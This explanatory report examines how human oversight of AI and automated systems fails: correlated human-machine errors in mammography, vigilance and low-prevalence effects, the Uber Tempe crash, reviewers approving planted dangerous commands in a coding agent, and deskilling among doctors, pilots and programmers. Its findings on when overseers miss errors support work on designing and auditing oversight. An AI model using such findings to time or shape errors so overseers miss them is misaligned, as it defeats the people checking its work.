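An overseer may miss an AI system's error because the AI has influenced them or because the case is hard for anyone. In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) treated a mammogram reader and a computer aid as two parts of one system, and modelled how often both would fail on the same case. The aid marked areas that might be cancerous so that readers would not overlook them.

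*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) then tested this with an unusually difficult set of 60 cases. Thirty of the cases were cancers, and the aid had missed 20 of them. Twenty readers saw the cases with the aid's marks, and 19 others saw them without.

| What the aid did | Cancers | Found by readers without the aid | Found by readers with the aid |
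|---|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 10 | 90% | 81% |
| Marked only other areas | 11 | 66% | 53% |
| Marked nothing | 9 | 46% | 21% |

Readers without the aid found only about 57% of the cancers it had missed, compared with 90% of those it had marked, so many cancers were hard for both the readers and the aid to detect. Readers with the aid found only about 39% of the cancers it had missed, which suggests that the lack of a mark also misled them. After the researchers excluded six cancers that were probably invisible on the films, readers with the aid still found only 33% of the unmarked ones, compared with 54% for readers without it.

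The readers with the aid also recalled slightly fewer healthy women for further tests, 10% compared with 14%, though the difference was not statistically significant. On these averages, d′ was about 1.3 with the aid and 1.5 without, while the criterion was 0.6 with the aid and 0.3 without. Much of the loss may therefore have come from readers being less willing to object. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that some readers searched unmarked films less thoroughly, and that others noticed something odd but were reassured by the lack of a mark.

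The researchers did not assign readers to the two groups at random, and no clinic would see so many of the aid's failures together. The readers had also learned in an earlier trial that the aid was usually reliable. But an overseer would be in a similar position if an update made a trusted AI system worse. Of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire, four thought the aid had missed its usual share of cancers.

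Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed an earlier trial in which 50 readers examined 180 cases both with and without a computer aid. The trial had found no significant average effect, but the reanalysis took into account the difficulty of each cancer and the skill of each reader. The aid raised the 44 less skilled readers' chance of finding one of the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points, and lowered the six most skilled readers' chance of finding one of the 15 harder cancers by 14.5 points.

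This seems to contradict the finding that experts resist wrong advice better. One possible explanation is that weaker readers seldom found the hardest cancers even without help, so their detection rate had less room to fall. The exact figure is uncertain because the researchers chose the groups after looking at the data, and six readers are very few. The result is still a reason to check how AI assistance affects an organisation's best overseers on its hardest cases, because a safety case may depend most on those overseers.

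### A person who finds 80% and an AI that finds 70%

Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, objects to calling an AI system unsafe because it identifies fewer than 70% of laboratory hazards by itself. In this view, safety depends on how many hazards a person and the AI both miss. For example, if the AI finds 70% of hazards, it misses 30 in every 100. A person who finds 80% would miss six of those 30, provided that the person's failures are independent of the AI's.

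But the result can differ even when the two accuracy figures stay the same. In every row below, the person finds 80 of 100 hazards and the AI finds 70.

| Overlap between their failures | Person's detection rate on the AI's 30 misses | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 |
| Independent | 80% | 6 |
| Half of the person's misses are also the AI's | 67% | 10 |
| All of the person's misses are also the AI's | 33% | 20 |

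In the last row, the AI adds nothing, because the pair miss the same 20 hazards the person would have missed alone. A safety case that assumed the person had an 80% chance of catching the AI's misses would be wrong by a factor of more than two.

The person and the AI together could miss more than 20 hazards in 100 if the AI changes how the person works. If the person found only 21% of the hazards the AI missed, as the mammogram readers did with unmarked cancers, the two together would miss about 24 in 100, more than the person working alone.

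Radpour acknowledges that the greatest danger comes from correlated errors, which can arise, for instance, when people defer to the AI without thinking. But the paper assumes that the errors of an AI adviser or auditor will be "largely uncorrelated" with lapses of human attention, and its calculations don't account for overlap. It cites clinical research in which AI support cut diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. That result shows that the AI found things people had missed, which can happen even when many of their failures overlap.

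### Do people and machines make different mistakes?

There is good reason to expect some difference, because software does not get tired on a night shift or stop noticing a hazard after months of routine work. It may also check things that people skip. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Several noted that AI reviewers had examined the papers' code, and one remarked that a human reviewer would not have opened it. These comments show that AI can complement people, but they don't show how often it does.

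An overseer's errors are most plausibly independent of the AI system's when they come from lapses of attention. A difficult case can lead both the overseer and the system to err, just as it can with two human checkers.

In a broader test, Berger and colleagues studied an arrangement in which a person and an AI each judge a case separately and, if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. In all ten datasets, this arrangement was more accurate than giving people AI advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. This supports the view that separate human and machine judgements are worth combining.

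However, the second person agreed with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right, and rejected its answer in only 47% of those where it was wrong. If human mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, these rates should have been about equal. People did worse on the cases the AI got wrong but still solved nearly half of them, so human and AI mistakes in these datasets were neither independent nor identical.

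The same results show that a system can become more accurate overall while catching fewer AI errors. When the AI was wrong, the separate-judgement arrangement was about 12 percentage points less accurate than ordinary AI advice. It was still more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. An organisation worried mainly about rare, harmful AI errors might reasonably prefer ordinary AI advice, despite its lower overall accuracy.

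### What one organisation would need to measure

A hospital could measure the overlap for its own tool using old scans with known diagnoses, including many that the tool actually got wrong. Each radiologist would read every scan both with and without the tool's output, in random order, with enough time between the two readings to forget the first. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) left at least four weeks between readings in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*.

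The unaided readings would show whether the scans the tool gets wrong are also harder for radiologists. Comparing aided with unaided readings of those scans would show how much the tool's output sways radiologists. For the safety case, the hospital should take the detection probability from the aided readings and report the false-alarm rate beside it. It should also report hard and easy cases separately, since the mammography trial's average concealed opposite effects.

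The number of AI errors in the test matters more than the total number of scans. If a radiologist caught 24 of 30 errors, the true detection rate would probably lie between about 61% and 92%. That range would exclude the 33% rate for complete overlap in the hazard example, but not the 67% rate for half overlap. A software company could run a similar test by giving AI-written changes that later proved faulty to reviewers who had not seen them and did not know which ones had failed.

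## How long do people stay alert when errors are rare?

The experiments in the previous section showed people many errors in a short time. An overseer at work may check hundreds of correct outputs before reaching a wrong one, and may work like this for hours. Two separate effects then make errors easier to miss. The vigilance decrement is a decline in detection that builds up with time on watch. The low-prevalence effect is a rise in the share of errors missed when errors are rare, and it affects even someone who has just started work.

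### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British aircrews used radar to search the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. The operators were well trained and had good reason to concentrate, but *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that they missed more signals the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

*Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev) describes a test that Mackworth devised. People watched a six-inch pointer move around a blank white face, one step every second. The pointer skipped a step twelve times in 20 minutes, and they had to report each skip. Among those who watched for two hours, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then declined more slowly. People who took a 30-minute break after the first half hour recovered completely.

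Mackworth also tried to motivate people. After an hour, one group received a telephone message urging them to try harder, and their performance rose sharply. Mackworth told another group in advance that an aircraft would enter a danger zone after an hour, and that they should then be on high alert and expect more signals. This warning made no difference. The interruption may have helped the first group more than the encouragement did.

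The decline in detection over time is better established than its size. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled 37 studies that used simple visual signals and found that nearly all of the decline occurred within about 35 minutes. The decline was small when the signal stayed still and larger when it moved, perhaps because people's eyes tired. Teichner also complained that almost all the studies left out important details of their conditions. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, reproduces results from three laboratories. In one, detection fell from about 85% to 75%, and in the other two from around 70% to just over 50%.

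These tasks were much simpler than reading a scan or a page of code, so the percentages do not apply to AI oversight. The timing is still concerning, because an overseer on an eight-hour shift would spend most of it past the point where detection fell in these tasks.

### Boredom or exhausted attention?

Psychologists still disagree about why people become less alert over time. Some think watching uses up a limited mental capacity, so people become less able to tell a signal from its background. Others think people stop putting in effort because the work is monotonous.

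Researchers can test these accounts with signal detection theory, because exhaustion should lower people's sensitivity (d′), while reluctance to report a signal should raise their criterion. Two teams applied the theory in 1963, and one found a higher criterion while the other found a lower d′. Some researchers later tried to reconcile such results by arguing that sensitivity falls mainly when events come quickly.

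A third possibility is that people look away or daydream. Someone who does this for five minutes misses every signal in that time, however obvious, which can look like a loss of sensitivity in the usual calculations. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes recent studies that measured lapses separately. One found that lapses, lower sensitivity and a higher criterion all contributed to the decline, but later ones found clear evidence only for lapses and a higher criterion. This favours disengagement over exhaustion as the explanation. Even so, people may not be able to stay alert simply by trying, since Mackworth's danger-zone warning had no effect.

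### When the target is rare

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Mackworth's signals were brief, but *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that in screening tasks the image stays until the searcher moves on. People therefore miss rare targets even when they can look for as long as they like.

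One reason is that they stop looking sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes studies in which people searching for rare targets looked at fewer objects, decided more quickly that nothing was there and became more reluctant to report a target. The rule for β in the previous section predicts some of this reluctance. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, a searcher should require 99 times as much evidence when 1% of images contain a target as when half do. But missing a bomb is far worse than opening a harmless bag, so the same reluctance is dangerous at an airport.

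Wolfe and colleagues later tested Transportation Security Administration officers, who screen passengers at American airports. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites that study, along with research on radiologists, as evidence that trained professionals are also susceptible to the effect. Real targets are often rarer than those in the laboratory. Breast screening in North America, for example, finds only three or four cancers per 1,000 women.

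In the hospital test suggested at the end of the previous section, a set of scans with many errors would give a more precise detection rate, but it would probably overstate the share of errors the same radiologists would catch on an ordinary shift, when errors are rarer.

### What happens as the AI improves

A safety case may count an improvement in the AI system while assuming that its overseers will keep catching the same share of errors. The example below shows how wrong that assumption could be. Its figures are illustrative, and an overseer sees every output.

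| | Old system | New system, as the safety case assumes | New system, with more misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Errors | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Share of errors missed | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Errors missed | 10 | 1 | 3 |

The error rate falls tenfold, but the number of missed errors falls only to about a third of what it was. The new system is still safer, but the safety case understates the number of missed errors by a factor of three. A smaller improvement could even increase that number. If the system's errors fell only by half, to 50, the overseer would miss more of them than before once the miss rate passed 20%. Halving the errors is unlikely to raise the miss rate that much by itself, since the fourfold rise in Wolfe's experiment followed a fiftyfold fall in the number of targets. But the errors that remain after an update may also be subtler, which would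 raise the miss rate too.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving the car, a modified Volvo, with a safety driver behind the wheel. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the driver was supposed to watch the road with her hands hovering over the steering wheel and her foot above the brake, take over in an emergency, and log unusual events on a tablet.

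Uber relied heavily on the safety driver's attention. The Volvo's own emergency braking was off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems were considered incompatible. Uber also designed its software to wait one second before acting in an emergency, and then to slow the car only gradually if hard braking could no longer prevent a crash.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Safety driver |
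|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds back from braking | Still looking down |
| 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Begins to steer |

The driver had completed at least three weeks of training, including practice with dummy pedestrians. She had covered the route 73 times with the software driving and had received a reward for her performance. Investigators ruled out inexperience and found no evidence of fatigue. But during the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the console, where she had put her phone. Her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip.

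She had a clear line of sight to the woman for at least 5.6 seconds, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The agency named her distraction as the probable cause and described it as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor a usually reliable system less carefully. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

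Uber had few ways of finding out whether its drivers were watching the road. Managers could check video from inside the cars but did so infrequently, usually after somebody reported a problem, and the company could not document how often. Even these checks caught 18 drivers breaking the rule on phone use between April 2017 and February 2018. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this driver's videos. In autumn 2017, Uber also cut the crew in each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars.

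After the crash, Uber put a second person back in the car. It installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. It also cut the maximum driving time per shift from ten hours to four, with a required break after two. The crash came 39 minutes into the drive, so the new limit would not have prevented it. The chime might have, because the driver looked down 23 times in the last three minutes, seven of them for at least three seconds.

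Uber also left the Volvo's emergency braking on and stopped its own software from withholding braking. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's path and found that the car's original braking system, with no action from the driver, would have avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but it is still better evidence than exists for the changes meant to keep drivers alert.

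### People who approve an agent's commands

Coding agents that ask permission also give people long runs of harmless requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) cites an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%.

A high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Users reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans, which suggests that they examine some requests more closely than others. However, people can reject a plan because they dislike it rather than because it is dangerous.

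In a more direct test, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

The fall from 17% to 5% resembles a vigilance decrement, although the testers who had already answered 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The low starting rate fits the low-prevalence effect. Anthropic's February risk report also acknowledged a lack of caution among people who approve commands, which fits the same effect. But the testers were not protecting their own files, so they may have cared less than a developer would. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show that its automatic check was better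 than frequent interruptions.

The same results show that a human check might add little to the automatic one. The automatic check missed 116 commands, and people refused only six of these, or about 5%. If the two checks had failed independently, people would have refused about 16. Adding the human check would therefore have reduced the share of dangerous commands that got through only from 11.0% to 10.4%.

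Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission requests or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request did not make clear what the command would do. For example, a short command to run a script does not show the user the script's code.

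People also check less for reasons other than inattention. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people said they checked an AI's work less when they were in a hurry or thought little was at stake, and some skipped checks on purpose. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites data showing that experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often. These users may be moving from approving each step to watching the work as it happens. A safety case could credit their interruptions only with evidence that they come in time. Experienced users who watch an agent for hours also face Mackworth's problem again.

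### Which remedies work?

**Shorter watches and rotation.** Breaks are the best-supported remedy for the vigilance decrement. Besides Mackworth's 30-minute break, *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1958 experiment in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends rotating overseers, which should help for the same reason if they move to a different kind of work. But neither breaks nor rotation makes errors more common, so a rested overseer would still be prone to the low-prevalence effect.

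That effect is harder to counter. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes, including making people search in pairs and forcing them to slow down. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one helped people detect more rare targets. The successful change was to give searchers occasional bursts of trials with many targets and tell them how they had done. These searchers also raised more false alarms, which suggests that the bursts made them more willing to report a target, but not necessarily better at telling targets from harmless items.

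Rewards can also help. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal, though rarity still affected performance more than reward did. The evidence for planting extra targets among real cases is weaker. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that this did not improve detection compared with having two people read each scan.

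Attention monitoring with a camera can show that a driver is looking at a phone, which would have mattered in Tempe. It is less useful for a radiologist or a code reviewer, who may look straight at an error while thinking about something else. A chime that warns an inattentive overseer also doesn't change what they expect to find.

One way to give people fewer and better-chosen alerts is to run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can damage. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox cut permission requests by 84%. That figure measures the burden on users, not how many dangerous commands they catch. The approach also depends on someone having set up the sandbox correctly.

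An automatic filter can reduce the number of requests a person reviews and make dangerous ones less rare among them. Suppose an agent issues 10,000 commands, ten of them dangerous, and a filter passes nine of the dangerous ones and 100 harmless ones to the person. The person now reviews 109 commands instead of 10,000, and about one in 12 is dangerous instead of one in 1,000. Coverage falls from 1.0 to 0.9. If detection rises from 0.14 to 0.6, the person catches about five dangerous commands instead of one or two, but nobody has established that detection would rise so far. The filter would reduce the number the person catches only if coverage fell by a larger factor than detection rose.

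The remaining requests also have to show what damage the command could do. *Shall We Approve?* tested automatic approvers on pairs of tasks with the same request and command, where only one task in each pair would do damage. Approvers that relied on the text tended to block both. Those that used the command's observed effects allowed less harm and blocked fewer safe tasks. A person who sees only the text can't tell the two tasks apart either, however alert they are.

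## How quickly do skills fade when AI does the work?

An overseer can be rested and attentive and still miss an error because they no longer know the work well enough. The rate of this loss varies across studies. In one experiment, pilots who stopped flying lost much of the mental side of instrument flying within four months but kept most of their physical control of the aircraft. One study of doctors found a decline in skill within three months of the introduction of AI, and another found no lasting decline.

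### Bainbridge's argument

When engineers automate a factory process, they usually leave people to watch the machinery and take over if it fails. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that these operators then lose the practice they need to take over. A skilled operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting with a few adjustments, but one who is out of practice overshoots. The process then swings above and below the target, and the operator can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or they have misjudged a control. Operators also take over mainly when something has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual.

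Knowledge fades too, because people find it harder to recall what they seldom use. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace practice, since operators learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Some who ran plants by hand came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over suddenly has no time for this, however well trained.

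Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators rarely step in. An organisation that automated the work to save money on staff may therefore have to spend some of those savings on training.

### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

Bainbridge also reported a concern that early automated plants relied on skills their operators had learned by running them manually, and that later operators would lack those skills. This differs from deskilling because someone who starts work after the AI arrives may never acquire the skill.

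*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a group of accountants who had used an automated system, without AI, for more than a decade. Researchers found that after the system was taken away, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. In *AI made me a better doctor* (The Straits Times, 2026), the physician Rachael Bedard writes that she finds AI useful because she has already mastered her job, but she worries about its effect on her students, who have not.

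A hospital would need to handle the loss of a skill differently from the failure to learn it. It can test experienced radiologists before introducing an AI tool and again later, and a refresher course may restore what they have lost. A new radiologist has no earlier score for comparison and may need to learn the skill from scratch.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence of deskilling from AI. In late 2021, four Polish clinics began using software that marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. The clinics used it on some dates and not on others, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations from before and after the doctors started working with AI. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies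 and averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

| Examinations | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, in the three months before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, in the three months after | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, in the three months after | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by six percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the image less when software marked growths for them.

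However, the study was observational, and the clinics became much busier at about the same time. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which gave the clinics room for other patients. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, even though the second figure excludes the first 100 at each clinic after the AI arrived. Busier doctors may have spent less time on each patient. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, the stage at which they inspect the bowel.

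The patients changed too. The later group included more men, who usually have more adenomas, so that should have raised the detection rate. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but Zhou thinks other differences between the groups probably affected the result. The two clinics with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls, which can happen by chance when an unusually good period is followed by an ordinary one.

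If AI caused the fall, it more likely did so by changing how carefully the doctors searched than by reducing their practice. They did only about 18% fewer unaided examinations than before, and people with decades of experience are unlikely to forget how to recognise an adenoma in three months. If their search habits changed, a hospital would need to restore those habits, and a course on what adenomas look like might do little good.

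It is also unclear how much the missed growths mattered. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed, from 0.062 before to 0.063 after. But the margin of error was about half that average, so the study could have missed a substantial decline.

### A trial that found no lasting loss

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least five millimetres across.

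| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first. For the experienced doctors, the statistical range includes a true rate as low as about 23%, but it narrowly excludes a fall as large as the one in Poland, if the two detection measures are comparable.

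The less experienced doctors are harder to assess because an average of nearly a year and a half passed between their first and third phases. Normal learning during that time could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

The two studies may both be right. Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after they had stopped using AI, while the Polish doctors were still alternating between days with and without it. A doctor who is used to waiting for marks on the screen might search less carefully on days when none appear, then recover after working without the software for a while. The experienced Norwegian doctors may also never have relied on the AI, since it did not improve their detection rate, in which case they had little reason to lose skill by using it.

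Of two reviews published in autumn 2026, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* called the studies of deskilling inconsistent, and *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of it in only one clinical study, the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study in which unaided detection did not decline after AI arrived, although doctors' growing experience could have affected that result. A safety case should therefore treat a fall like the Polish one as a possibility to test for in the staff it covers, and shouldn't use six percentage points as a standard rate of decay.

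### Pilots kept their hand skills better than their thinking

Aviation has older and more detailed evidence. In 1971, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to fly on instruments, then tested them after four months without flying. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports that the pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations. Earlier research on skill retention had similarly found that physical skills last well if people learn them thoroughly, while mental skills need frequent practice however well people first learned them.

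Automation does much of an airline pilot's work. Casner and colleagues put 16 Boeing 747 pilots, with an average of almost 18,000 flight hours, in a simulator and took away different parts of the automation. Only two ever practised with all the main automatic aids switched off, yet the group's instrument scanning and control of the aircraft were still mostly sound.

Navigation was much worse. None of the pilots practised navigating without the flight computer, and only one completed the test without a significant error. Seven passed the point for abandoning the landing at least two nautical miles off course or announced it at least three miles too early or late. Three descended below the minimum safe altitude for the approach. Most could still operate the older navigation equipment. Their serious mistakes came from failing to check the chart and work out what should happen next.

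The researchers also made instruments fail without the usual automatic warnings.

| Faulty instrument | Pilots who noticed a problem | Pilots who diagnosed it | What happened to the aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter | 16 of 16 | 13 | 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their altitude |
| Heading indicator | 15 of 16 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
| All airspeed indicators | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 came close enough to a stall to set off the warning |

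An organisation that measured only whether its overseers noticed something odd would have given these pilots nearly perfect scores. Many of their failures would lower the probability of intervention in the formula from the first section.

Casner and colleagues had no earlier test scores for these pilots and no comparison group, so they could not measure how much skill each pilot had lost. Unlike a real colleague, the co-pilot also had instructions not to point out problems. The pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, which may mean that following the automation closely helps preserve skill. But pilots who are easily distracted might do worse on such a test anyway.

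Physical skills also fade. *Flying the Needles* (2016), a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots making an approach by hand, concluded that automation erodes fine control of the aircraft. *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) found that the amount of practice and training had a significant effect on how well 57 Airbus pilots flew by hand. Casner's pilots were a little rusty too, so the studies disagree mainly about how serious the loss is.

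Overseeing AI is much more like the mental tasks than the physical ones. A code reviewer has to remember how a system is meant to behave, follow what an agent has changed and notice when something is wrong. If the pattern from aviation applies, these abilities would be among the first to fade.

### Programmers who never learned the library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested what happens when people use AI to do work they have not yet learned. They recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who knew Python but not Trio, a library for running several tasks at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. Half were randomly assigned an AI assistant that could write the complete answer if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

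In research published by Anthropic, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could have been due to chance. The largest gap in quiz scores was on questions about finding and explaining faults in code, which is a large part of a code reviewer's job. The group without AI ran into more errors during the task and had to fix them alone, and the researchers think this practice helped them.

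Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Twelve relied on it to write or repair their code and averaged about 33%. Another 12 asked it for explanations or asked only conceptual questions, and averaged about 69%, as high as the group without AI. But the participants chose how to use the assistant, so the second group may have been more capable or more interested from the start.

The experiment did not measure deskilling, since nobody had knowledge of Trio to lose. The quiz also came soon after the task, so it can't show whether the gap would last. But the experiment does show that someone can complete a task with AI and understand the work poorly a few minutes later. A company should not assume that its engineers understand code just because their names are on the changes.

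Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, argues that two competitive programmers can produce the same work with AI even if one used it to practise more effectively and the other to avoid practising. Among newer programmers who reached a major contest that bans AI, those whose practice records shifted more towards signs of AI use tended to do better without it. Yao suggests that the qualifying rounds had already removed people who used AI in place of practice. The data are observational, but they support testing overseers without AI, because their assisted work may not show which of them have the skill.

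### Assistance that teaches

AI can also help people learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) brings together trials that tested people without AI after they had used it. The clearest comparison involved about 1,000 high-school students learning mathematics. Students who could get answers from an AI tutor did 48% better in practice than students without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam. Students who used the same AI model, instructed to give hints, did 127% better in practice and showed no detectable loss in the exam.

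Other trials had conflicting results. In one, people who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than others on a surprise test 45 days later. In another, access to an assistant raised unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained after a week. People who had asked the assistant for explanations gained the most, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had access. Fan cautions that it is plausible but unproven that effort drives learning, because researchers have randomly assigned different kinds of AI help but not how much of the thinking people do themselves.

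There is weaker evidence from medicine. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reported that doctors who had trained with AI later did better in independent colonoscopies than doctors who had trained without it. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so differences between individuals could easily explain the result.

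This research suggests that AI assistance doesn't always harm skill. But most tools that need an overseer are designed to finish work, and the maths students did worse after that kind of help. A company that says its AI tool trains its reviewers should show that those reviewers improve on tests taken without AI.

### Skills that stop mattering

Some of the skills that fade may not be worth keeping. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and hospital executive, says he once worried that surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open a patient's abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, surgeons could deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

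That example supports giving up a skill once better equipment handles the emergencies it was for. It does not show that surgeons could safely have given it up 20 years earlier. The same reasoning applies to skills that AI takes over. Shen and Tamkin expect that programmers will have less need to remember the exact wording of commands, which a tool can supply, but will still need to find faults in AI-written code. A safety case can stop requiring a skill if it no longer relies on people using it.

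van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter published under the Polish study's title, suggest that doctors may simply have moved their effort elsewhere. With software looking for growths, they might concentrate on exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding which growths matter. If this had made the doctors and AI better as a team, one would expect examinations with AI to find more adenomas than the doctors had found alone before. They found slightly fewer, 25.3% compared with 28.4%, although the difference was not statistically significant and the changes in patients and workload affect this comparison too.

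### Three skills a safety case should keep apart

A safety case that relies on "skilled radiologists" should specify whether they must be able to read scans alone, judge an AI tool's readings, or take over when the tool fails, because a radiologist may be good at one of these and poor at another.

The Polish study measured unaided work in another field, which corresponds to radiologists reading scans alone. Radiologists need that skill when the tool is unavailable. It also helps them find bleeds the tool has missed, since they have no mark to examine. As an illustration, if their detection probability fell by the same proportion as the Polish detection rate, it would drop from 0.8 to about 0.63. With the coverage and intervention figures from the first section, about 72 of the tool's 100 harmful errors a year would then remain, instead of 64.

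But a test of unaided reading can't replace a test of judging the tool's output. A radiologist might pass the unaided test and still be misled when the tool marks nothing, as the earlier mammography experiment suggested. Another who has become slower at reading scans alone might still be good at rejecting the tool's false alarms.

Taking over adds time pressure and an unfamiliar situation. If the tool stops working at midnight, the radiologist may have to read a queue of scans that the software would normally have sorted by urgency. The pilots in Casner's study noticed nearly every instrument failure, but most did not act in time to keep the aircraft out of trouble. The hospital should therefore test the whole takeover, including the backlog, before relying on it.

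### Keeping skills in use

Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and Norwegian studies, told Lenharo that there is no established solution to deskilling. Some evidence supports the available methods, but it comes mostly from other fields.

Regular work without AI is one proposed way to maintain skills. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift. van de Sande and colleagues propose scheduled periods without AI in hospitals, with performance measured separately with and without it. But the Polish clinics still did almost half of their examinations without AI after its introduction, and unaided detection fell anyway. Either the fall had another cause, or unaided days are not enough by themselves. A clinic that tries this should also tell doctors how they did on those days, so that a decline doesn't go unnoticed.

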